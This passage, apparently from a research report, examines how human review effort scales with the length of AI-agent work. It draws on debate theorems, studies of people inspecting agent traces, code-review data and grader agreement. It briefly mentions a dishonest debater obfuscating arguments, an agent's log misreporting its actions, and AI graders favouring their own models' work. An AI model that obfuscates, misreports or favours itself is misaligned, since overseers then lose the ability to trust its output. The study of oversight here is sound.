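| Each decision is either novel or routine | The agent gets some novel decisions right, which lowers the coefficient but leaves effort linear |
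| Verification requires inspecting the output | Tests or formal proofs can make verification time constant |
| The person knows what they want from the start | They have to react to partial results, so effort is at least linear |
| The agent doesn't learn during the task | Fewer decisions need a person as the task goes on, so effort may grow only logarithmically |

The claim that nothing lies between linear and constant effort holds only if the coefficients don't depend on task length. Suppose the agent learns from each answer, and the chance that decision number t needs the person's input is 1/√t. The person would settle about 19 of the first 100 decisions and 62 of the first 1,000, so the number they settle would grow with an exponent of about 0.5. If the chance fell as 1/t, they would settle about 5 of the first 100 and 7 of the first 1,000. Liang considers learning the most likely way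 for the model to fail, but argued in March 2026 that no current system learned this way during a task.

The claim is also about very large tasks. In another part of the paper, Liang uses a formula in which effort on routine decisions grows logarithmically. With 1% novelty, effort is

H = 0.01E + 0.99 × 2 log₂E + 0.05E

The linear terms eventually dominate, but slowly. The exponent is 0.43 between 10 and 100 decisions and 0.62 between 100 and 1,000. So a firm could measure an exponent well below 1 on all the jobs it delegates, even if effort becomes linear for longer ones.

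Review can be sublinear in a similar way when an agent reuses its own work. Suppose the trading agent writes one function for converting price data and applies it to every market. The engineer spends two hours reviewing the function and three minutes checking how the agent used it in each market. She needs 2.5 hours for 10 markets and 4 hours for 40, so her review time grows with an exponent of 0.34. If the agent keeps adding markets, the three-minute checks will take up most of the review time and the exponent will approach 1. It stays below 1 only if new material makes up a continually shrinking share of the work.

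Review time grows in proportion to the number of parts in the task if the reviewer reads each part once and each takes about the same time. At 30 minutes per part, 10 parts take 5 hours and 40 parts take 20 hours.

Review time grows faster than the task if the reviewer also has to check the parts against each other. A task with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 parts make 45 pairs and 40 parts make 780. If each part takes 30 minutes to review and each pair takes one minute, going from 10 parts to 40 raises the total from 5.75 hours to 33, an exponent of 1.26. From 40 parts to 160 the exponent would be 1.57, and it would approach 2 as checking pairs took up nearly all of the time. Liang's list of ways independence can fail omits this one, although interdependence between decisions can increase review time as well as reduce it.

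Good design limits the number of pairs to check. If each part interacts with only three others, 40 parts have 60 connections, and the total grows linearly again. A long report is also easy to check if every figure has to agree with one central table, because the reviewer compares each figure only with the table.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) examined comments on code written by agents and found that reviewers mentioned code outside the change more often in larger repositories. This suggests that they check new work against more of the existing code. But the study didn't measure review time, and it compared projects of different sizes rather than tasks of different lengths.

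Liang's model counts pairs of people when several share a task, because each pair has to coordinate. The team size that finishes soonest grows only with the square root of E, so the number of pairs grows in proportion to E. Total effort is roughly 1.5 times what it would be without coordination, but it still grows linearly with E.

### Proving software correct

The best evidence of faster-than-linear growth comes from formal verification, in which people write a proof that a program meets its specification and a computer checks every step. *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) analysed 15,018 lemmas (intermediate results) with about 215,000 lines of proof. Many of the lemmas came from the proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The length of a proof grew with the square of the size of the statement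 it proved. In related work on seL4, *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) found that human effort grew in proportion to the length of the proof. Together, these results suggest that a statement twice as large takes about four times as much work to prove.

Size was the number of distinct definitions in a statement, excluding any that the proof never used. Without that exclusion, the relationship was usually much weaker. Klein and colleagues also cite a wider study in which the quadratic pattern held for only about 50 of 200 collections of proofs, although those were mostly about software.

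Verifying later changes can also take a lot of time. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), adding one feature to seL4 required about a person-year of re-verification because the team had to update so many existing proofs.

Writing a proof is much more demanding than an ordinary review, so an exponent of 2 is probably too high for the trading program. The quadratic pattern also applies to individual statements, so if a program has twice as many separate parts and each needs a proof of the same size as before, total effort only doubles. Effort rises faster when each statement has to cover more of the system.

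### Auditing larger companies

Financial audits point the other way. Bell, Knechel and Willingham (1994), in *An Exploratory Analysis of the Determinants of Audit Engagement Resource Allocations*, studied the hours that one large accounting firm spent on 249 audits between 1986 and 1989. They divided the clients into ten equal groups by assets, and five of the groups appear here:

| Client group | Average assets | Average audit hours | Hours per $1 million of assets |
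|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest tenth | $1.3 million | 257 | 193 |
| Fourth | $6.4 million | 404 | 63 |
| Seventh | $24 million | 778 | 32 |
| Ninth | $100 million | 1,314 | 13 |
| Largest tenth | $1 billion | 5,700 | 6 |

Plotting the logarithm of audit hours against the logarithm of client assets gave a slope of 0.44, so doubling a client's assets raised audit hours by about 36%. Economists call this slope an elasticity. It ranged from 0.36 for senior auditors to 0.52 for junior staff, who did a larger share of the work on larger audits.

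Some of this apparent saving comes from fixed hours that don't depend on the client's size. For clients with assets below $25 million, the best-fitting straight line had an intercept of 264 hours, about as long as an average audit in the smallest group. This intercept is the audit's equivalent of k, and the slope of 0.44 doesn't account for it. Between the fourth group and the largest, the averages give an exponent of 0.52. If the same 264 hours applied to every client, subtracting them would raise the exponent to 0.72. The logarithmic line also underestimated the hours for the very largest clients.

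Hours depended on complexity and risk as well as size. Among clients with more than $25 million in assets, a very complex business took about 740 more hours than a simpler one of the same size, and a low-risk client took about 670 fewer. If an agent's longer jobs are also more complex, a firm that looks only at length will attribute the effect of complexity to length.

There are two main reasons not to use 0.44 or 0.72 as an estimate of b. First, auditors examine samples rather than every transaction. Second, they look for errors large enough to matter to the company as a whole, and a billion-dollar company can tolerate larger errors than a small one. An engineer who samples a long program may save time in the same way, but she applies a different standard from someone who reads all of it.

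A company's assets also don't measure how long its accounts took to prepare. If preparation time, like audit time, grew with assets to the power of 0.72, the two times would be proportional and b would be 1. If preparation time grew in proportion to assets, b would be 0.72. Bell and colleagues had no preparation times, so their data can't distinguish between these cases.

Until a firm has measured its own exponent, it can reasonably plan with b = 1 and check that the budget still works at 0.7 and 1.3. It can lean towards 0.7 if the work reuses the same parts, or towards 1.3 if all the parts have to be consistent with each other.

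### How few judgements a debate needs

In AI safety via debate, a proposed way of supervising AI, two models argue opposite sides and a person judges. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that, under certain conditions, the number of human judgements needn't grow with the length of the work.

In the simplest version, one model writes out every step of its work. The other looks for a mistaken step and points to it, and the judge checks only that step. If the step is wrong, the first model loses. The judge can also question separate copies of each model, which makes it harder for a model to change its answers. An honest model can always win with only a little more computation than the task takes. The judge therefore needs to check only one step, whether the work has a hundred steps or a million.

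People don't always agree, so the paper also treats human judgement as partly random. Suppose a model is reviewing research on caffeine and leaves out a study because its method is flawed. The model has to state the probability that a person would agree the method is flawed, say 75%. If the other model objects, human raters vote, and the first model wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

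The number of votes this needs depends on K, a measure of how much a small change in the raters' probabilities can affect the final answer. It grows with K², which links the result to the growth exponent:

- If K stays the same as tasks get longer, the number of judgements is constant, equivalent to b = 0.
- If K grows with the square root of the number of steps, the number of judgements grows linearly, equivalent to b = 1.
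- In the worst case, K grows in proportion to the number of steps, equivalent to b = 2.

Debate saves human effort on long tasks only if the conclusion isn't too sensitive to many uncertain judgements. Even if the number of human votes needed stays constant as tasks get longer, it can be enormous. With the constants in the paper's written protocol, settling one dispute takes about 20 million votes when K is 1. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and the paper's advice is to trust those instead.

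The theorem also assumes that a person could have checked the whole argument given enough time, and that both models can predict human judgements very accurately. It allows for random disagreement between people but not for mistakes they consistently make. The human judgements are for training the models. Once the models are in use, people would accept an answer without reviewing it if the opposing model found no fault in it.

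*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a debate the judge has to read. For a computation of s elementary steps, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough, which is about 23 bits for a million steps and 33 for a billion. Most of those bits identify which step to look at. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake when checking a step.

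Because real models have limits, a dishonest one might make an argument so convoluted that an honest opponent can't find the flaw in a reasonable time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a method for preventing this when the honest model can break its argument into solvable parts and the conclusion doesn't depend on very precise answers to many of them. Without such a breakdown, the method may reject a correct argument.

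The engineer could try a rough version of debate on the trading program by asking a second agent to find the function most likely to change the results, and then checking that function herself. The theorems wouldn't guarantee that the second agent had found the worst fault. They also deal with the number of judgements, not the minutes each one takes. If the function depends on choices the first agent made throughout a 40-hour job, she may have to read much of the program before she can judge the function.

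## Checking how many errors reviewers miss as work gets longer

If the engineer takes the same eight hours to review a program twice as long, the firm can't tell from her time log whether she worked more efficiently or skimmed. To find out, it needs her detection rate, the share of the program's errors that she finds. If a program contains ten errors and she finds six, the rate is 60%. Her review comments cover only those six, so the firm needs another way to find the other four.

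### Measuring the detection rate

One way to estimate how many errors an engineer misses is to have a colleague add known mistakes to a copy of the program, then count how many she finds when she reviews it. Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate. If she finds six, the 95% confidence interval for her detection rate runs from 26% to 88%. If she finds 30 out of 50, it runs from 45% to 74%. The firm should also count her false alarms, because a reviewer who flagged every line would have a detection rate of 100%.

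Planted errors tend to be too easy to catch. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) compares real and planted bugs in the same 42 hardware designs, with twelve AI models as reviewers. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. A typical planted bug swaps one operator for another, while the real ones were in code that other language models had generated to look right. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), researchers put bugs into AI-written code for 917 students, and most of these bugs were also small, local changes.

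Omissions are harder to find because the reviewer has nothing on the page to notice. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in research papers. All the AI systems struggled with omissions, and there were seven errors that no system found. A firm can make its test more realistic by reusing mistakes its agents made on earlier jobs, including skipped steps.

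The other way to measure detection is to compare the review with a later, much more thorough one. If the second review finds the engineer's six errors and four more, her estimated rate is 60%. This is probably too high, because the second review misses errors too. If it missed another five, her true rate was 6 out of 15, or 40%. *One note in three* (2026) reports a very thorough review of notes that AI products wrote from medical consultations. Twelve search passes turned up possible errors, and a panel rejected about nine in ten. The final count is a minimum, since it leaves out any error that every pass missed or that the panel wrongly rejected. Planting a few errors before the second review would show roughly what share of errors it misses.

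### Detection rates on short work

Reviewers miss many errors even when the work is short. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites two trials in which researchers sent peer reviewers papers with major errors planted in them. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten errors. In the other, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine errors (29%), and short training courses helped only modestly.

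Programmers did somewhat better with AI-written code in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent to produce six short Python functions, two of which had a silent defect, meaning a mistake that the automatic checks didn't catch. One billing function, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants noticed 32 of 71 silent defects (45%) and fixed 28.

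Most people who missed a defect had made some effort to check. Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of them the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they tested a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. In five of those 35, the participant had the evidence on screen but didn't realise what it meant.

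Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 programmers an even smaller job: judging assertions, which are one-line statements of something that should be true when a program runs. The programmers judged correct assertions with 74% accuracy and incorrect ones with 49% accuracy, about the same as guessing. They were similarly confident about both, and explanations in plain English did not help overall.

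### Three studies of people checking agent traces

An agent's trace gives the reviewer more evidence, but reading all of it can take hours. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people use these traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, who worked with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its normal display lists every step, with summaries and screenshots.

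In the first study, participants ran three jobs at once, such as putting a pizza in an online basket and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The final result was wrong in 16 of 31 completed attempts. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant believed a log entry that showed the agent adding three items to the basket, which held only two. Participants found the step list long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

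The second study tested three shorter displays for finished tasks. The flowchart showed the main steps in order. The citation display explained the answer in text linked to screenshots. The specification listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants could still open the full trace.

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
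|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 77% | 525 seconds |

Summarising the steps made the trace quicker to understand but hid mistakes in how the agent carried them out. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process looked reasonable. The ranking of the displays is less certain, because each display was used with different tasks and people spent longest on the specification.

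For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace, so that clicking on a requirement opened the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. The counts below are calculated from the averages in the paper.

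| | Original display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because participants rejected fewer right answers. They caught 54% of the errors with either display. With the new display, people who caught an error did so 15% faster, and people who missed one were more confident that nothing was wrong. The study had too few participants to rule out a modest improvement in detection, and the confidence interval for the rise in false confidence nearly reaches zero. A firm that looked only at review times would have concluded that the new display was better.

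### Code reviews at Cisco

None of those experiments varied the length of the work. The best-known evidence on length is a 2006 study of code written by people. SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software, analysed 2,500 reviews by 50 Cisco developers over ten months, covering 3.2 million lines of code. CM Crossroads' *largest case study code reviews ever*, SmartBear's own summary, recommends reviewing no more than 200 lines at a time, or 400 at most, and reading no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. It concludes that a reviewer who reads more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

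The advice to stop after an hour has weaker support. SmartBear got the hour by dividing the 400-line limit by a speed of 400 lines an hour, then added that many other studies had found that concentration falls after 60 to 90 minutes.

If the trading program has 3,000 new lines, reading it at 400 lines an hour takes seven and a half hours, close to the eight the engineer has been spending. An engineer with only two hours would have to read 1,500 lines an hour.

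The study measured effectiveness by defect density, the number of defects found per 1,000 lines. Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* reports that the analysts counted defects by reading the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. They counted an average of 32 per 1,000 lines, and none in 61% of the reviews. Density was highest in changes of under 200 lines and below average in 87% of the reviews faster than 450 lines an hour.

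Defect density, the number of defects found per line, equals the number of errors per line multiplied by the share reviewers catch, so it falls if either one does. Suppose reviewers find 30 defects per 1,000 lines in small changes and 15 in large ones. They may be catching half as large a share of the errors in the large changes, or the large changes may contain half as many errors per line because much of the code is routine. Nobody knew how many errors Cisco's code contained, so the study can't separate these two explanations. For the same reason, it can't support the widely repeated claim that reviewers who keep to these limits catch 70 to 90% of defects.

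Reviewers found hardly any defects in changes that the author had annotated before the review. SmartBear looked through 300 such reviews and concluded that the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. Conley suspected that the notes had made reviewers less critical. Agents now routinely explain their own changes, so a low defect count in their work could also mean either that the agent caught its own mistakes or that its explanation made reviewers less critical.

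In the same study, reviewers found fewer than 20 defects an hour in 94% of reviews, whatever the size of the change. A reviewer who finds 15 defects an hour and always stops after an hour would find 75 defects per 1,000 lines in a 200-line change and 15 per 1,000 lines in a 1,000-line change. So at least part of the apparent effect of size could come from reviewers spending too little time on large changes.

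### Newer tests of length

Newer studies that vary length mostly use AI reviewers. *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o detected planted errors significantly less often in design documents longer than 5,000 characters, though current models may well do better. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), an automated checker caught errors in longer medical answers less often, but the correlation was weak (−0.16) and even the wordiest model's answers had a median of only 492 tokens.

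The closest data on human reviewers show whether projects accept agents' code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites an analysis in which larger changes were less likely to be merged, whichever agent wrote them. Many rejections happen because a reviewer abandons the change, someone has already submitted the same one, or an automatic test fails, so the lower merge rate may not mean that reviewers find more faults in large changes.

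No published experiment seems to have asked people to review AI work of different lengths with a known number of errors. The case that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors in longer work therefore rests on Cisco's ambiguous figures, tests on AI reviewers and several plausible causes.

### Why detection might fall

The simplest cause is a fixed time budget. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error that is present is

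s = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where V is the time spent checking and κ is the average time it takes to find the error. Each extra hour finds less than the one before. If the engineer catches 80% of errors in eight hours, κ is about five hours. A program twice as long gives her twice as much to search, so κ doubles to ten, and the same eight hours catch only 55%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that this pressure will grow because agents can produce more research than reviewers have time to read carefully.

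Fatigue would make the engineer miss more errors even if she had unlimited time. It should affect whatever she reads last, and she can reduce it by spreading the review over several days. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that using an AI assistant increased the mental workload of people reading code, because they had to follow the code and check the assistant at the same time. The extra workload was about the same for small and large pieces of code. The study measured workload rather than missed errors, so it only indirectly supports the idea that long reviews wear people out.

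Some errors are visible only when a reviewer compares distant parts of the work. A report might define profit as before tax on page 3 and use an after-tax figure on page 60, though each page is correct on its own. Longer work has more distant parts to compare, and by page 60 the reviewer may have forgotten the definition. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on 90 planted mistakes in research papers. The checker caught 54% of the mistakes in cross-references and 67% of those in formulas, but with so few mistakes, the gap could be chance. In the trial with 203 peer reviewers, 68% missed that a paper's results didn't support its conclusions. This error clearly spans distant parts of a paper, but the reviewers missed about the same share of the other major errors.

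A good opening can also make a reviewer less careful. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study accepted a wrong answer because the agent's first steps seemed logical. Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar effect between tasks. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If one correct result makes people less careful, 20 sound pages at the start of a report could do the same.

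Lijo tested how trust affects an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that was checking short financial briefs. Thirty percent of the drafts contained errors. When Lijo told the model that the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. With the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. The model corrected every wrong figure it looked up, so the false reassurance did harm only by making it check less.

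Better agents could make this worse for human reviewers. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, argues that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee because users become complacent. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

A firm can find out which causes affect its own reviewers by planting errors and changing one condition at a time.

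| Possible cause | What to change | Result if the cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Give half the reviewers twice as many hours | They find more errors throughout the work |
| Fatigue | Let half spread the same hours over several days | They find more of the errors near the end |
| Distant parts | Plant some errors that show on one page and some that need two | Reviewers miss more of the second kind, especially in long work |
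| Trust from the opening | Put an obvious mistake near the start of half the copies | Those reviewers find more of the later errors |

### What linear review time can hide

Suppose the 40-hour trading program contains ten errors and the engineer catches 80% of them in eight hours. The firm then delegates an 80-hour job that has 20 errors, the same rate per hour of work, and again gives her eight hours to review it.

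| Job | Errors present | Detection rate | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| 80 hours, detection holds | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| 80 hours, detection falls | 20 | 60% | 8 |

Even if she keeps her detection rate at 80%, twice as many errors get through. If it falls to 60%, four times as many get through, or twice as many per hour of the agent's work as before. Lijo's formula gives a slightly larger drop, to 55%.

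If another eight hours of review would bring her back to 80%, she would catch four more errors, or one for every two hours. The extra time is worthwhile if a missed error would take more than two hours to fix, as it probably would in trading software.

Now suppose the firm gives her 16 hours for the longer job from the start. Her review ratio is then 0.2 on both jobs and her growth exponent is exactly 1, whether she catches 80% of the errors or only 60% because of fatigue or errors that span distant parts of the work. If she catches 60%, Lijo's formula implies that she would need about 28 hours in total to reach 80%. Review time at a constant detection rate would then have risen from 8 hours to 28 while the task doubled in length, an exponent of 1.8.

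A finding that review time grows linearly is hard to interpret without detection rates at both lengths. A manager who plans with b = 1 because it fits the logged review times may be accepting lower quality on every long job. Even 28 hours may be too few, since the formula assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any error, but she won't find one she lacks the knowledge to recognise.

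### Signs that a review was too shallow

A firm can't plant errors in every job, but it can look for signs that a reviewer checked too little. Asking reviewers how thoroughly they checked, compared with their own usual standard, is more informative than asking how confident they are. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people who had missed a silent defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed another, and they rated their checking almost a point higher (out of 5) on the one they fixed.

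More useful signs come from the record of the review:

- The reviewer spent much less time than she usually does on work of that length. Participants took 5.8 minutes on average when they missed a silent defect and 10.8 when they resolved it, although fixing the defect accounts for some of the difference.
- She read code at more than about 1,000 lines an hour.
- Her reviews take about the same time however long the work is.
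- She relied on the agent's own tests, reran an example it supplied or asked it to check itself.
- She approved the work because the approach looked sensible, and didn't name a figure, file or source that she had checked.
- Her comments are all about the opening pages or the first few files.
- She never compared one part of the work with another, even though the parts have to agree.
- She can't say which requirements she left unchecked.

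## Deciding how many graders a long deliverable needs

If the firm suspects that the engineer's review of the trading program was too shallow, it can ask a colleague to review the program independently. Matching verdicts are reassuring, but reviewers who reject almost everything would usually agree whatever the program's quality. Before paying for a second or third reviewer, the firm should find out how often its reviewers agree on this kind of work and how much of that agreement is due to chance.

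### Agreement and chance

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects it for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each grader gave verdicts at random, at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two engineers judge the same 100 programs and agree on 80 of them.

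| Each engineer accepts | Both accept | Both reject | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 programs | 40 | 40 | 80% | 50% | 0.6 |
| 10 programs | 0 | 80 | 80% | 82% | −0.11 |

Suppose two engineers each accept 10 of 100 programs, but never the same one. They agree on 80% of the programs, slightly less than the 82% expected if each accepted 10% at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

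In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), an AI judge agreed with the researcher's safety-risk labels 72% of the time, but kappa was only 0.14. The judge missed all 11 items the researcher had labelled as risky. A judge that always answered "no risk" would have agreed with the labels 80% of the time.

Researchers often measure agreement among three or more graders with Fleiss' kappa, which averages agreement over all pairs of graders and pools their verdicts to estimate how often they would agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works with missing verdicts and graded scales.

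### Agreement on deliverables

GDPval's experts agreed 70.8% of the time on whether an AI deliverable was better than a professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues counted it as half an agreement when one expert called a tie and another had a preference, so the experts gave identical verdicts less than 70.8% of the time. The researchers didn't calculate kappa, arguing that it suits their three-point scale less well. As a rough guide, if graders preferred the AI's version 40% of the time and never called a tie, chance agreement would be 52% and kappa about 0.39.

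The *Remote Labor Index* reports much higher agreement, 94.4%, on whether to accept an AI's freelance project. But the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects, and graders who reject nearly everything will agree on most projects by chance. If each grader accepted 3% of the work, chance alone would produce 94.2% agreement, and the reported 94.4% would give a kappa of only 0.04. If each accepted 5%, kappa would be 0.41.

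When the same benchmark's graders compared two AI deliverables, they gave the same answer 56.9% of the time and flatly disagreed 5.9% of the time. If, in the remaining cases, one grader called a tie and another preferred one deliverable, agreement would be about 75% under GDPval's scoring method. That is slightly higher than GDPval's figure, even though the freelance projects took people 28.9 hours on average.

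Experts agreed least on some very short documents. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored AI-written research proposals of roughly 280 words. When they worked alone, their preferences between two proposals matched 53% of the time, about the same as guessing.

TASTE's headline figure for human agreement is 77%, but that is for 92 pairs of proposals chosen to be clear-cut. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after a discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues then compared that preference with scores from researchers outside the discussion. Often no single outsider had scored both proposals, so the team drew the two scores separately, which probably makes the 77% a little too low. On the 50 pairs where one outsider had scored both, agreement was 83%. A firm that has to judge every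 proposal it receives should expect agreement closer to 53%.

### Agreement on traces

In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three people annotate each of several hundred failed agent traces. At least two of the three agreed on the type of error, such as whether it contradicted the task or something earlier in the trace, in 98.2% of customer-service traces and 91.9% of coding traces. These figures are less impressive than they look, because almost all the final customer-service labels fell into two types, and three people guessing at random with those frequencies would also produce a matching pair about 98% of the time.

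Agreement on which step caused the failure is more informative:

| Source | Average steps per trace | What the annotators had to identify | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, customer service | 29 | Step that caused the failure | Fleiss' kappa 0.91 |
| Qi and colleagues, coding | 120 | Step that caused the failure | Fleiss' kappa 0.67 |
| Li and colleagues, coding | 20 to 44, depending on the agent software | Step that caused the failure | Cohen's kappa 0.73 |

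The 0.67 overstates how often annotators agree on coding traces in general. Qi and colleagues started with 110 traces and dropped the 24 on which all three annotators chose different steps. Pairs of annotators agreed 67% of the time on the remaining traces, but 52% of the time across all 110. The annotators had also seen suggestions from three AI models, which may have drawn them towards the same step. The 0.73 comes from CodeTracer, where Li and colleagues labelled the traces themselves and had a second person independently label a random 15%.

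Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, also asked annotators which agent or component was responsible for a failure. Before any discussion, agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72 on that question and 0.64 on the exact step.

People also agree less about how an agent worked than about whether it succeeded. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, asked pairs of annotators to judge both process and outcome on the same 103 web tasks. If an agent acts sensibly but can't get past a login page, it succeeds on process and fails on outcome. The annotators agreed on the outcome 79.6% of the time (kappa 0.57) and on the process 72.8% of the time (kappa 0.45). The gap is only seven tasks, so chance could explain it, but it fits the idea that judging whether steps were reasonable is more subjective.

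### Length or subjectivity

Rosset and colleagues' comparison used the same traces and annotators for both questions, so length can't explain the gap. The 53% agreement on 280-word proposals also shows that experts can disagree about very short work. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), by contrast, two experts agreed almost perfectly (kappas between 0.97 and 1) when they checked AI responses to physical hazards against specific requirements, such as naming the source of the risk.

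Length probably matters more when graders have to locate an error. Qi and colleagues separately studied 50 failed traces, which averaged 7.6 errors each, only one of which annotators had marked as causing the failure. Longer traces contained more errors, which gave annotators more plausible steps to choose from. The fall in kappa from 0.91 to 0.67 fits this explanation, but the longer traces were also about code instead of customer service, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. The 40% agreement in LongRCA Bench, whose traces were longer still, also fits this explanation.

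Discussions recorded in TASTE suggest which disagreements would grow with length. In 23% of cases, a researcher had misread the proposal or both had found the text confusing, and there are more chances for that in a longer document. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work or different views of what mattered, which wouldn't necessarily increase with length.

None of these studies varied the length of the work while keeping the question and the kind of work the same. The evidence suggests that the question graders are asked explains most of the differences in their verdicts on deliverables, and that length adds to disagreement about where a trace went wrong. A firm whose graders often disagree should therefore check whether they are applying the same standard before it hires more.

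### What a majority vote adds

Suppose a deliverable is either acceptable or not, and each grader is right with probability p. Two independent graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

A = p² + (1 − p)²

which gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1))/2

With an agreement rate A of 71%, each grader has a probability p of about 82% of being right. A majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 92%, and a majority of five is right about 96% of the time.

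The table combines these results with GDPval's 109 minutes per review and 404 minutes per task. Percentages in brackets are shares of the task time.

| Graders | Right verdicts | Total time if all of them grade | Average time if grading stops once the majority is settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 109 minutes (27%) | 109 minutes (27%) |
| 3 | 92% | 327 minutes (81%) | 250 minutes (62%) |
| 5 | 96% | 545 minutes (135%) | 388 minutes (96%) |

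If the first two graders agree, a third can't change the verdict, so the firm needs a third only for the 29% of deliverables on which the first two disagree. This saves 77 minutes per deliverable compared with always using three graders. Rosset and colleagues also used a third person only to break ties.

Even so, moving from one grader to three takes about 25 hours of extra grading for each wrong verdict it prevents, or 39 hours if all three always grade. The average GDPval task takes less than seven hours, so the extra graders are worthwhile only when a wrong verdict does far more harm than having to redo the work. They also make it harder for delegation to save time. If three people always review GPT-5's work, the break-even success rate from GDPval's cost rule rises from 28% to 82%.

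For the trading program, three eight-hour reviews would take 24 hours, or 60% of the time the job would have taken. The firm might accept that for software that controls large trades, but probably not for an internal report.

Extra graders help much less when agreement is low. At the 53% agreement in TASTE, the same formula implies that each grader is right 62% of the time and a majority of five only 72%. Agreement may also fall as agents improve. GDPval's experts agreed most on the weakest models' work, which was easiest to tell from a professional's, and the *Remote Labor Index* predicts less agreement as AI deliverables become more complex.

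### When the calculation fails

The calculation assumes that graders make mistakes independently, are all equally accurate on good and bad work, and never call a tie, and that every deliverable has a true verdict. GDPval includes ties, so using its 71% as agreement on a yes-or-no question is only an approximation.

The most doubtful assumption is that graders make errors independently. Graders in the same occupation have similar training and may all overlook the same fault. Suppose they all give the same wrong verdict on one deliverable in ten, and any two of them still agree 71% of the time overall. Each grader is then right 72% of the time, instead of the 82% implied by independent errors. A majority of three is right 80% of the time and a majority of five 85%, and adding more graders cannot raise this above 90%.

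The firm can't detect this problem from agreement alone, because the formula has a second solution in which each grader is right only 18% of the time and agreement is still 71%. The firm has to compare the graders' verdicts with something outside the group, such as planted errors or later evidence of whether the work held up.

An AI model may not be an independent grader either. GDPval's automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, only five percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another. But its agreement with experts was lower on work by capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to evidence that models often favour their own work. If the same kind of model wrote and reviewed the trading program, it could make the same mistake in both.

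Some questions also have no correct answer. If two researchers disagree about a proposal because one values novelty more, a vote measures which preference is more common. That may be enough for a design meant to please many clients, but the firm could often get a more useful answer by deciding for itself how much novelty matters.

### Pooling errors instead of votes

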